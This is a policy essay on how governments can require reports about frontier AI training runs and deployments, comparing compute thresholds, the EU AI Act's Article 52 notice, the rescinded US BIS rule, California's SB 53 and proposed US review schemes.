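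A rule made in six weeks is more likely to be wrong than one made more slowly. The CDC limited that risk by recommending a pause of a few months and making the change permanent only after the studies. An AI authority could likewise issue a temporary rule that lapses unless further evidence supports it. In the example, such a rule might cost 5 instead of 20, and then even a 10% chance of danger would justify it.

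### Rules drawn from what firms choose to say

A government that learns about AI mainly from AI companies may end up with the rules those companies want. The California Assembly analysis notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose in their frameworks and reports on new models. Developers have to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, but they choose the method. A company could describe at length the dangers it has under control and cover the others in one sentence.

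Suppose the companies in the example leave out half of the dangers that the imperfect report would have revealed. The report then catches 40% of dangerous cases instead of 80%, and its value falls from 5.5 to 2.3. If the companies also exaggerate dangers whose regulation would hurt their rivals, and this raises false alarms from 5% to 15%, the value falls to 0.5.

CDC also received incomplete reports, but it knew roughly how incomplete they were and could allow for it. It could also compare them with hospital records from Minnesota and from a large health insurer in California. Busy doctors who forget to send a form probably don't omit embarrassing cases more often than others. Companies might, and a regulator can't correct for this without knowing which way each company's reports are biased.

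ARI complains that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Verification was therefore fairly weak when the law passed. The 2026 laws may strengthen it by setting up a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of those laws, told CBS News that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework".

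Rule makers can also seek accounts from people with different interests. California accepts incident reports from the public as well as from developers, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary ones from users. Employees can warn the Attorney General. None of these people sees everything a developer sees, and some will be mistaken or hold a grudge. But if a company says a model is safe and its own staff say it is dangerous, a legislator at least knows what to ask about.

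## Which AI training runs and deployments would be covered

A developer can give advance notice of a training run only if it knows beforehand that the run will be large enough to report. For most language models, it can find out with one calculation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token.

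Suppose a developer plans to train a model with one trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens. The run will need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. The developer has to settle the parameter and token counts before training starts, so it will know by then that the run is at the threshold.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the active ones. A model with five trillion parameters that uses one trillion per token would need the same 10^26 FLOP.

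The formula is fairly accurate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, applied it to Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

A developer can also estimate a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run in seconds, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieve. For 23 models with enough published information to try both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

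Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer may use either method to estimate training compute if it believes the estimate is within 30% of the true figure. It should make the estimate before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the EU threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer should keep tracking its compute in case the total rises above it.

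### Why governments count computation

Governments care about what a model can do rather than how much compute was used to train it, so ability would be a better trigger for reporting if anyone could measure it in time. But nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before its release.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a separate paper with the same main title, therefore recommends compute as an "initial filter". A developer can estimate compute before training, the calculation takes few resources, and using less compute generally makes the model worse. Models above the threshold would get a closer look, and tests of the finished model would help decide what precautions it needs. Heim also worked on the study with Erben, so the two endorsements are not independent.

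More training compute usually produces a more capable model, but the link is loose. Erben and colleagues say that compute predicts average performance across many tests better than performance on any one of them. They cite a small model whose score on a standard maths test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide who should report, though it identifies dangerous models poorly.

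The EU also considers the type of model, and its duties apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather does not qualify, however much compute its training used.

### Choosing between 10^25 and 10^26

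California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the revoked US order also used, is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute falls between the two. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, but the duties on general-purpose models continue as planned, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Outsiders can't count the models above either threshold, because developers seldom publish their training compute. Erben and colleagues forecast the number above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. The number above 10^26 must be much smaller, since the largest training runs probably passed that level only in 2025.

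A range that wide makes it hard to plan a regulator's staffing. If an official needed a day to read each notice, 25 notices would take one person five weeks, and 2,007 would take eight people one year. A reporting duty would at least give the regulator an actual count to use instead of a forecast.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They think that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current threshold covers many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Raising it would help only for a while, because the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about eighteen months. If models of all sizes keep growing that fast, about as many will exceed 10^26 by then as exceed 10^25 now.

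There is also a case for lowering thresholds over time. As training becomes more efficient, a model that would once have needed 10^26 FLOP may need only a fraction of that while being just as dangerous. However, society may have learned to defend itself against those dangers by then, and a lower threshold would cover more small companies.

The right threshold depends on what developers must do once they cross it. A low threshold is fine for a one-page notice, which takes little time to write or read. It is harder to justify for the EU's full set of duties, which includes testing the model, reducing its risks and protecting it from theft. A law could sensibly require a short notice at 10^25 operations and the more demanding duties only at 10^26.

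### Reporting computing clusters

The former US order had a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together. Companies had to report the existence and location of any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second at full speed. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. According to Erben and colleagues, the AI company xAI built the first cluster of that size in Memphis in July 2024.

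At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and language model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of their top speed. At 40%, the run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Training compute | What the number triggers | Time on a 10^20 cluster at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
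| 10^23 FLOP | The EU's usual test for a general-purpose model | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | The EU's presumption of systemic risk | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's law and the former US order | 29 days |

A duty to report clusters gives the authority early notice, because a company plans and builds a cluster months before it trains anything there. The duty also covers owners who rent their chips to other companies, so the authority can ask them who their customers are. But a cluster report doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or doing something else, such as answering users' questions.

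A duty to report large clusters can't replace a duty to report training runs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, about a sixth of the number that would trigger a cluster report. At 40% of full speed, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six months. The threshold for training runs would still cover such a run.

A duty to report computing clusters would also work less well in the EU than in the United States. Around three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would depend on other governments to tell it about most of them.

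### Fine-tuning and modified models

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, for example to follow instructions or answer medical questions. When the original developer fine-tunes a model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the compute to the model's total. A developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning would have to notify the Commission. California's SB 53 also counts the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model.

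Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning takes around 1% as much compute as the main run. The highest share they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to measure a model again every time someone adapted it. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after the main run to improve the model's reasoning, which weakens the case for ignoring later training.

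When one company fine-tunes another's model, a reporting rule has to specify which of them reports. The Commission's guidelines treat the second company as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, the second company becomes a provider once its fine-tuning uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The original model in this example was already in the systemic-risk category, so the modified model is too, and the second company has to notify the Commission.

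If the second company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, it should use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk category.

The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to very large models but miss major changes to small ones. But the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one-third, and the maths example shows that much less training can change a model considerably.

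Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point to another approach in California's vetoed SB 1047, which had a second threshold for further work on a model that was already covered. A separate threshold makes sense because a small change to a very capable model can matter more than a large change to a weak one. But it should be high enough to leave out the many businesses that adapt a model for ordinary office work.

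### Reinforcement learning and distillation

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as maths problems, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts can take more computation than training on them. For example, a developer might have a model make 100 attempts of equal length and train it on the best ten. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six, so the attempts take 200 units of computation and the training takes 60. The six-times formula counts only the training, which is less than a quarter of the total.

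The European Commission deals with this by telling developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. That includes compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away. The same rule should cover the 90 discarded attempts in the example.

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, often a larger one. In the EU, the second model's developer counts the compute used to generate that output if it isn't public, but not the compute used to train the first model. Casper and colleagues would count both, because the second model would be less capable without the first. Erben and colleagues object that nobody can reliably work out how much the first model's training contributed to the second.

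The EU can partly address cases like this by placing a model that falls below the threshold in the systemic-risk category if it is as capable as the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This gives no advance notice, because someone has to recognize the model's abilities first.

There is a similar disagreement about experiments. The Commission does not count exploratory research that helps only because the staff learn from it. Casper and colleagues would count all of a project's technical work, including abandoned versions of the model. Their approach captures more of the effort behind a model, but the Commission's is easier to apply before the main run, when the developer may not know which experiments will prove useful.

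Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data, so that the rules don't discourage it. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training because it often also improves a model's abilities. The Commission leaves out safety tests but counts any training that changes the model's parameters.

### Runs across several sites

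A developer may spread one training run over several data centres. An EU developer's total still covers all the compute that went into the model, wherever the chips were. A cluster duty is less suited to these runs because it applies to each installation separately.

If several organisations train a model together, they need to know which of them should report. The European Commission decides case by case which one is the provider, but says it is usually the group's coordinator. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer. The simplest reporting rule would be to name one organisation that must file and require the others to give it their figures.

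### Heavy computation at the time of use

Some models give better answers when they work on a question for longer, so their abilities depend partly on how much computation they use after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU threshold nor the former US order attached any duty to this computation.

Adding the computation used to run a model to the total would not work well, because the total would then mostly measure popularity. The model in the first example uses about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so processing 50 trillion tokens would take as much computation as its training. A popular homework helper might reach that number quickly, while a hacking tool with ten users never would.

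It would make more sense for developers to test a model with as much computation as its users will be able to give it, and to report the results. The results could go in a deployment report, but they would come too late for advance notice of training.

### Triggers based on money

SB 53 already uses revenue alongside compute. A developer that crosses the compute threshold has extra duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold spares small companies some paperwork. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a new company can train a very large model with investors' money before it has any customers, while a large supermarket chain may not train frontier models at all.

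Training cost is closer to what regulators want to know, but it changes with the price of computing. Suppose renting a chip costs $2 an hour, and the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. If the rental price halved, the same run would cost $70 million. A $100 million threshold would cover the run at the original price but not at the lower one, even if the resulting models were identical.

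Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duty. A developer that pays to use another company's model in its own project may not know how much computation that took, but it knows what it paid. Using two thresholds also gives some protection if one of the figures is wrong. But it would require more accounting, and the cost threshold would need regular updates.

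A threshold based on research and development spending would cover failed experiments and work on better training methods, which a threshold for a single run mostly misses. Companies also set their research budgets in advance, so they could report to the authority early. But a drug company or carmaker may spend billions on research that has little to do with AI, so the law would have to define AI research, and companies would have to separate its salary and equipment costs from their other spending.

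### Covering the company instead of the model

To apply any of these rules, a government must be able to tell where one model ends and the next begins. This is getting harder because developers update models often and may come to train them continuously. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of related models instead, partly to avoid repeating the same requirements for nearly identical models.

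If a company has to report on all its important AI work, the authority doesn't need to decide whether an update counts as a new model. It can also ask about distilled models and models the company never releases. A company-wide duty suits an authority that wants to follow a few developers closely over many years.

The law still needs a threshold for which companies it covers, which could again be based on compute, revenue or spending. Compute seems the best starting point because it identifies companies training very large models before the training is finished. Once a company crosses the threshold, the reporting duty could extend to its other advanced models and their uses. The duty could end after, say, three years without a large run, so that a company that leaves the business doesn't have to report forever.

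A model's measured abilities could be a second trigger for reporting. If a covered company finds that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, for example, it should have to report the finding, whatever the model's size. This trigger works only if the law also requires companies to test for such abilities.

### When a deployment should trigger a report

Public release is the easiest deployment to define, because it has a date. In the EU, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there, whether as a download, through an online service or inside an app. The same event could trigger a duty to report releases.

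Rules for models used only inside a company are harder to apply. The European Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that decides which customers get refunds would probably be covered. It is less clear whether a model that only helps researchers design its successor would be, since the AI Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

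A law aimed at internal use would need to define when a company must first report a model. It would be better to require a report when the model first does real work with access to important systems, such as changing the company's code or running experiments on its own, than when a certain number of employees have access. Even with only five users, a model could do a lot of damage if they let it control a computing cluster. Ordinary testing in a closed environment would not require a report. California's quarterly summaries avoid the need to date the start of internal use, but a company could use a new model for almost three months before the next summary is due.

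Developers should also have to report large enough changes to a model after deployment. EU product guidance allows officials to treat a product as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type, but AI developers may make many small changes instead. Suppose a company updates a model every week, each time using 1% of the original training compute. Each update looks minor, but after 34 weeks they add up to more than a third of the original compute. A threshold for modifications should therefore apply to the total of all changes since the last report.

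Measuring compute would still miss some of the most important changes, because a company can connect a model to the internet, give it access to a bank account or remove a safeguard without further training. A rule on substantial modification should cover new permissions and weaker safeguards as well as new training.

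## Advance notice of training runs

Two governments have tried to make companies report large training runs as well as the resulting models. The United States proposed a detailed scheme in 2024 and dropped it before it took effect. The European Union has had a simpler one since August 2025.

### The American scheme

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large, general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health.

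Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that the order relied instead on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. According to the Commerce Department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Act lets the President require reports, inspect companies' records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what an industry can do. The government therefore wanted reports even though it could already audit AI companies, at least for such studies.

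One good reason for the US government to require advance notice of large training runs was that it did not know how many companies were carrying them out, planned to, or had enough chips to do so. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls and surveys of the defence industry, sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent duty to report every quarter, which would also apply to companies it had not identified.

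Under the proposed rule, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, so a notice in April would cover plans up to 15 October. Whether a training run had to be reported would depend only on the amount of compute, not on the model's expected abilities.

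The first email could be very short. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. The questions had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protects it from interference
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company protects them from theft
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company did about them
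- anything else that bears on the model's safety or on national security

BIS could add further questions without writing a new regulation.

A company that had reported a run and then had nothing more to report would have had to confirm this by email for seven quarters in a row, so BIS would have known to ask why if the emails stopped. But a company that had never sent a notice would not have had to send these emails, so a newcomer hiding a training run would have looked the same to BIS as one with no run to report.

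The paperwork was fairly light. BIS expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and thought between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year on it, or $50,000 at $150 an hour. That is very little for a company that spends $140 million on a single run.

### What companies reported and why the scheme ended

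BIS wrote that it had collected the information the order called for, so some companies answered the 2024 survey. BIS did not name them or describe their answers. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing such information unless the President decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defence.

BIS's estimate of "between zero and 15" companies is strangely vague, given that the agency had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS may have wanted to protect the companies. Or none may have crossed the threshold, since BIS noted that 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use.

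Critics objected to both the trigger and the legal basis. Omaar (2024) objected to using compute thresholds as the trigger in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation. This objection matters less if developers only have to file a short notice than if they face heavier duties. The law firm Freshfields worried more about the export controls that might follow the reports.

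The legal basis was more awkward. According to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, the order was driven by broad concerns such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses but rested on a law about national defence. BIS tried to solve this by justifying every question in military terms. For example, BIS said it needed test results because the armed forces could not rely on a model that behaved unpredictably. That is a sensible reason to ask about models the armed forces might buy, but it would be a weak one for asking about harm to consumers.

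Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal that November. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The quarterly notices never started, so nobody knows whether companies would have reported honestly or whether officials would have used the information. If Congress had written the reporting duty into a statute, the president would have needed another vote of Congress to end it.

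### The European notification duty

Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notice must include enough information to show that the model meets this condition (European Commission, *Article 52*). For most companies this probably means the compute estimate and the figures behind it. Article 52 does not require the company to report where the chips are or how it will protect the weights.

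The notice goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives an email address for it and says the office has practical guidance on what to send.

A company can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. It might show that the model performs far below the best models on standard tests. But a company that notifies the Commission before training has no finished model to test, so it can only predict how the model will perform.

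The Commission can also put an unreported model in the systemic-risk category, so a company that hides a model delays the EU's extra duties but does not escape them if the Commission finds out. A company with new evidence can ask the Commission to reconsider the classification after six months.

The least certain part of the duty is when a company "knows" that its model will cross the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines call for an estimate before the main training run. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but it says that they are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that disagreed about when the two weeks began could take the dispute to court.

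The European Commission reports that since 2025 the AI Office has received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risk. It is unclear how many developers have sent notices under Article 52, or whether any notice arrived before training began. Companies with models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission may not hear about some older models until then.

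### One training run under both schemes

Suppose the American rule had survived, and a US company plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a model it will sell in America and Europe. The company uses the cluster from the previous section, which performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so the run takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. Suppose also that BIS sends its questions 15 days after each notice and the company always answers on the last permitted day.

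| Date in 2027 | What the company does | What BIS learns | What the European Commission learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Approves the project | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10 March | Settles the model's size and estimates its compute | Nothing | Nothing yet, but the two weeks begin |
| 24 March | Prepares for training | Nothing | The run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and by how much |
| 15 April | Prepares for training | The company plans a run above 10^26 by 15 October | Nothing new |
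| 30 May | Finishes preparing | The training plans, the security measures and who will hold the weights | Nothing new |
| 1 June | Starts training | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| 15 July | Continues training | The run is under way, and any plans up to 15 January | Nothing new |
| 27 August | Finishes training | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| 29 August | Starts safety tests | Answers about the run itself | Nothing new |
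| 1 November | Releases the model | Nothing new | Nothing new under Article 52 |
| 29 November | Sells the model | The results of the safety tests | Nothing new |

The European Commission is notified of the run three weeks before BIS, but BIS receives much more information before training starts. Article 52 requires no progress reports during training, although the Commission can request more information under its other powers. BIS receives the safety test results four weeks after the model's public release. It could demand them sooner under the Defense Production Act, but it would have to do so on its own initiative.

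Both schemes can fail to give any advance notice. A company could decide on 16 April to train a model, start on 1 May and, using this cluster, finish a run of just over 10^26 FLOP on about 30 May. Under the American rule, its next notice would not be due until 15 July. This would probably be rare, because companies usually plan the largest runs many months ahead.

The European deadline works better for a sudden decision but is too slow for a small run. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about three days on this cluster, so if the company estimated its compute the day before starting, it could finish training with more than a week left to send the notice. Even in the main example, the company could wait until 31 May to make its estimate and notify the Commission on 14 June, two weeks into the run. The Commission might reply that the company must have known by 1 February, because a project of that size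 would obviously exceed 10^25 FLOP.

A law could avoid most of these problems by requiring notice a fixed time before training starts, say 60 days, with an update if the plan changes much. Companies would sometimes report runs they later cancelled, but this would waste little effort if the notice was a page long.

Neither scheme lets the authority stop a run just because a company has reported it. Advance notice is useful mainly for security, since thieves can copy a model's weights during training. An official who learns early that a company's security is poor can press it to improve before there are weights worth stealing. Advance notice also gives the authority time to find testers with the right expertise and security clearances.

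### Which office should receive the notice

BIS had the advantage of already running confidential surveys of industry. It also planned to use an existing White House approval for those surveys, so it would not have needed new permission under the Paperwork Reduction Act. But companies that report their plans to the office in charge of export controls may worry that it will use those controls against them.

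Events have made this worry more reasonable. On 12 June 2026, according to LawAI, a legal research institute, the Trump administration used export control powers to stop the AI company Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. The administration was concerned about the model's hacking abilities and did not need a report on a training run to act. But a company deciding how much to tell an export control office would probably consider the case.

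An intelligence agency such as the National Security Agency can keep secrets and has experts who can test a model's hacking abilities. It is less suited to passing information to people who write public rules. Its job also includes breaking into foreign computers, so it may be tempted to see a model's dangerous ability as something to use.

The Energy Department is another possibility, because its laboratories have nuclear weapons experts and some of the world's fastest computers. The Senate's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would put a compulsory evaluation programme in the department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

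A dedicated AI office can build expertise in all these subjects only if it has enough money and staff. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that politicians would tone down the centre's findings, while others hoped the arrangement would bring it more influence and money.

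A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would establish the centre in law and authorise $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would make it a much better recipient of notices. A civilian office with a budget and duties set by law seems the best choice, provided it can call on the NSA and the Energy Department for help with particular tests.

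Beyond sharing information within government, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers also report safety information to other companies and outside experts. This makes sense for a newly discovered hazard, because a rival may have the same problem, but much less sense for a training plan, which would mainly help the rival compete.

### How much detail to ask for

A first notice needs only the facts that help an official decide whether to ask for more. These are probably the company's name and a contact, the expected dates, the estimated compute, the location of the chips, and who will control the weights. The notice can leave out the training method and the exact mix of data, which the official does not need for that decision and which competitors would most like to have.

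BIS's two-step process was good in this respect, since with at most 15 companies reporting, BIS could have read every notice and written different questions for each one. The European notice is about as short but less useful for security, because a company can prove that it will exceed 10^25 FLOP without mentioning its security.

The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would help an authority organize its information by giving each model its own record. BIS, by contrast, would have received a series of emails about each company. They set the registration deadline at public deployment, which is too late for advance notice of training, but a developer could open the record when it plans the run and add the test results and release date later. If the model caused an incident two years after that, an official could quickly look up the size of the original run and what the company had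 said about the model's risks.

A registry of planned training runs would include some models that companies never finish. The authority should keep those records, because a run abandoned after a failed safety test may be more informative than one that went well.

### Protecting trade secrets and model weights

Information about training runs could help a spy as well as a competitor. A full set of answers to BIS's questions would list the country's largest computing clusters, their locations and their security measures. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it. Under the proposed rule, companies would nevertheless send their first notices to an ordinary departmental email address.

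An authority can reduce this risk by not holding the most sensitive details. A company could report that it has a written plan for protecting the weights, and officials could visit to read it without taking a copy. Audit access is better than reporting here because someone who broke into the government's files would not find the plan. The authority also does not need to hold the weights to know that a training run is happening.

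Legal protection for the reports also matters. The Defense Production Act strictly bans disclosure, but the California summaries suggest that legislators can learn little from reports they are not allowed to read. Publishing totals is a possible compromise, but it works badly in an industry with few companies. If only two companies report planned runs in a quarter, one of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the other of 5 × 10^26, and the authority publishes the total of 8 × 10^26, each company can subtract its own figure to find the size of the other's planned run. Stating that there were fewer than five runs above 10^26 would reveal much less and still help a legislator considering a change to the threshold.

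The EU has chosen more openness. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. If the Commission listed a model as soon as it received the notice, competitors could learn about it months before its release. Adding models when they go on sale would be more sensible.

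### Voluntary access under the June 2026 order

The Trump administration created its own scheme for examining new models almost a year and a half after rescinding Biden's order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing.

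An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In the example, a company that planned to give its model to partners on 1 October could give the government access on 1 September, five days after training ends but three months after it begins.

Under the framework, a company need not tell the government anything and the government cannot insist on seeing the model, so it creates neither a reporting duty nor audit access. It also suits advance notice poorly, because the director of the NSA decides which models qualify by testing their hacking abilities, which cannot be done before training.

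The administration finished the framework by early August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September the White House had still not published it, and neither the government nor the companies had to say who had taken part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

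De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, but argues that it should publish the threshold for review. Export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key length or computer speed that a rule covered, and kept its assessment methods secret. A secret threshold is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, since a company can ask whether its model qualifies, but it would be unworkable in a compulsory one, because a company can't obey a duty without knowing when it applies.

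De Mooy also doubts that the scheme has been truly voluntary. She thinks companies have probably calculated that resisting the government would harm them more than cooperating. The action against Fable 5 came ten days after Trump signed the order and, by her account, shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. If companies cooperate for this reason, the government may learn a good deal without a reporting duty, but only from companies it already knows about and only while it keeps pressuring them.

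Officials have since turned to a separate voluntary accord with six large technology companies. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House's list of milestones does not include advance notice of training runs.

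### The American AI Security Act

Some members of Congress want to make government review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them, and again before deploying substantially modified versions. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

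The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer generally could not deploy the model until it had followed the NSA's recommendations, which is much closer to licensing than to reporting. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

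In the example, a company that submitted its model on 1 September would have an answer by 1 October, or by 31 October if the NSA needed the extension. It could still release the model on 1 November if it had little to fix. The NSA would learn far more about the model than BIS would have learned from its questions, and would do so before the public could use the model, but it would learn nothing before training began. What the company could do with the model in the meantime would depend on whether "deployment" included internal use.

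The NSA could also miss its 60-day deadline if many models arrived together. Suppose it has enough staff to review two models at a time, and each review takes 30 days. If five companies submit models on the same day, the NSA can finish four in time, and the fifth company can release its model without a completed review. Advance notice of training would let the NSA see the rush coming several months earlier and hire people or borrow them from other agencies. A compulsory review would therefore work better with a reporting duty.

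In mid-November the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

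## Reports on internal use, release and incidents

Once a company has trained a model, a government may want to know how the company uses it, when the public will get it and whether anything goes wrong. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has rules on all three.

### Internal use and release in California

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months, but a developer can set a different reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

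A company that made no assessment in a given quarter would apparently have nothing to summarise. It can't put off assessments forever, because SB 53 also requires it to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages this risk, and to follow that framework. But the company decides how and how often to assess the risk, and the state receives only a summary. A page stating that the company had looked at its internal models and found the risk acceptable might be enough to comply.

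A developer must publish a "transparency report" on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. Developers can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they generally have to describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

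Developers publish the transparency report on their websites and don't have to send it to the state, so officials may learn about a model no earlier than its customers do. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding those who mainly help to develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report, and the quarterly summaries would be the state's only routine source of information about it.

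### What counts as a critical safety incident

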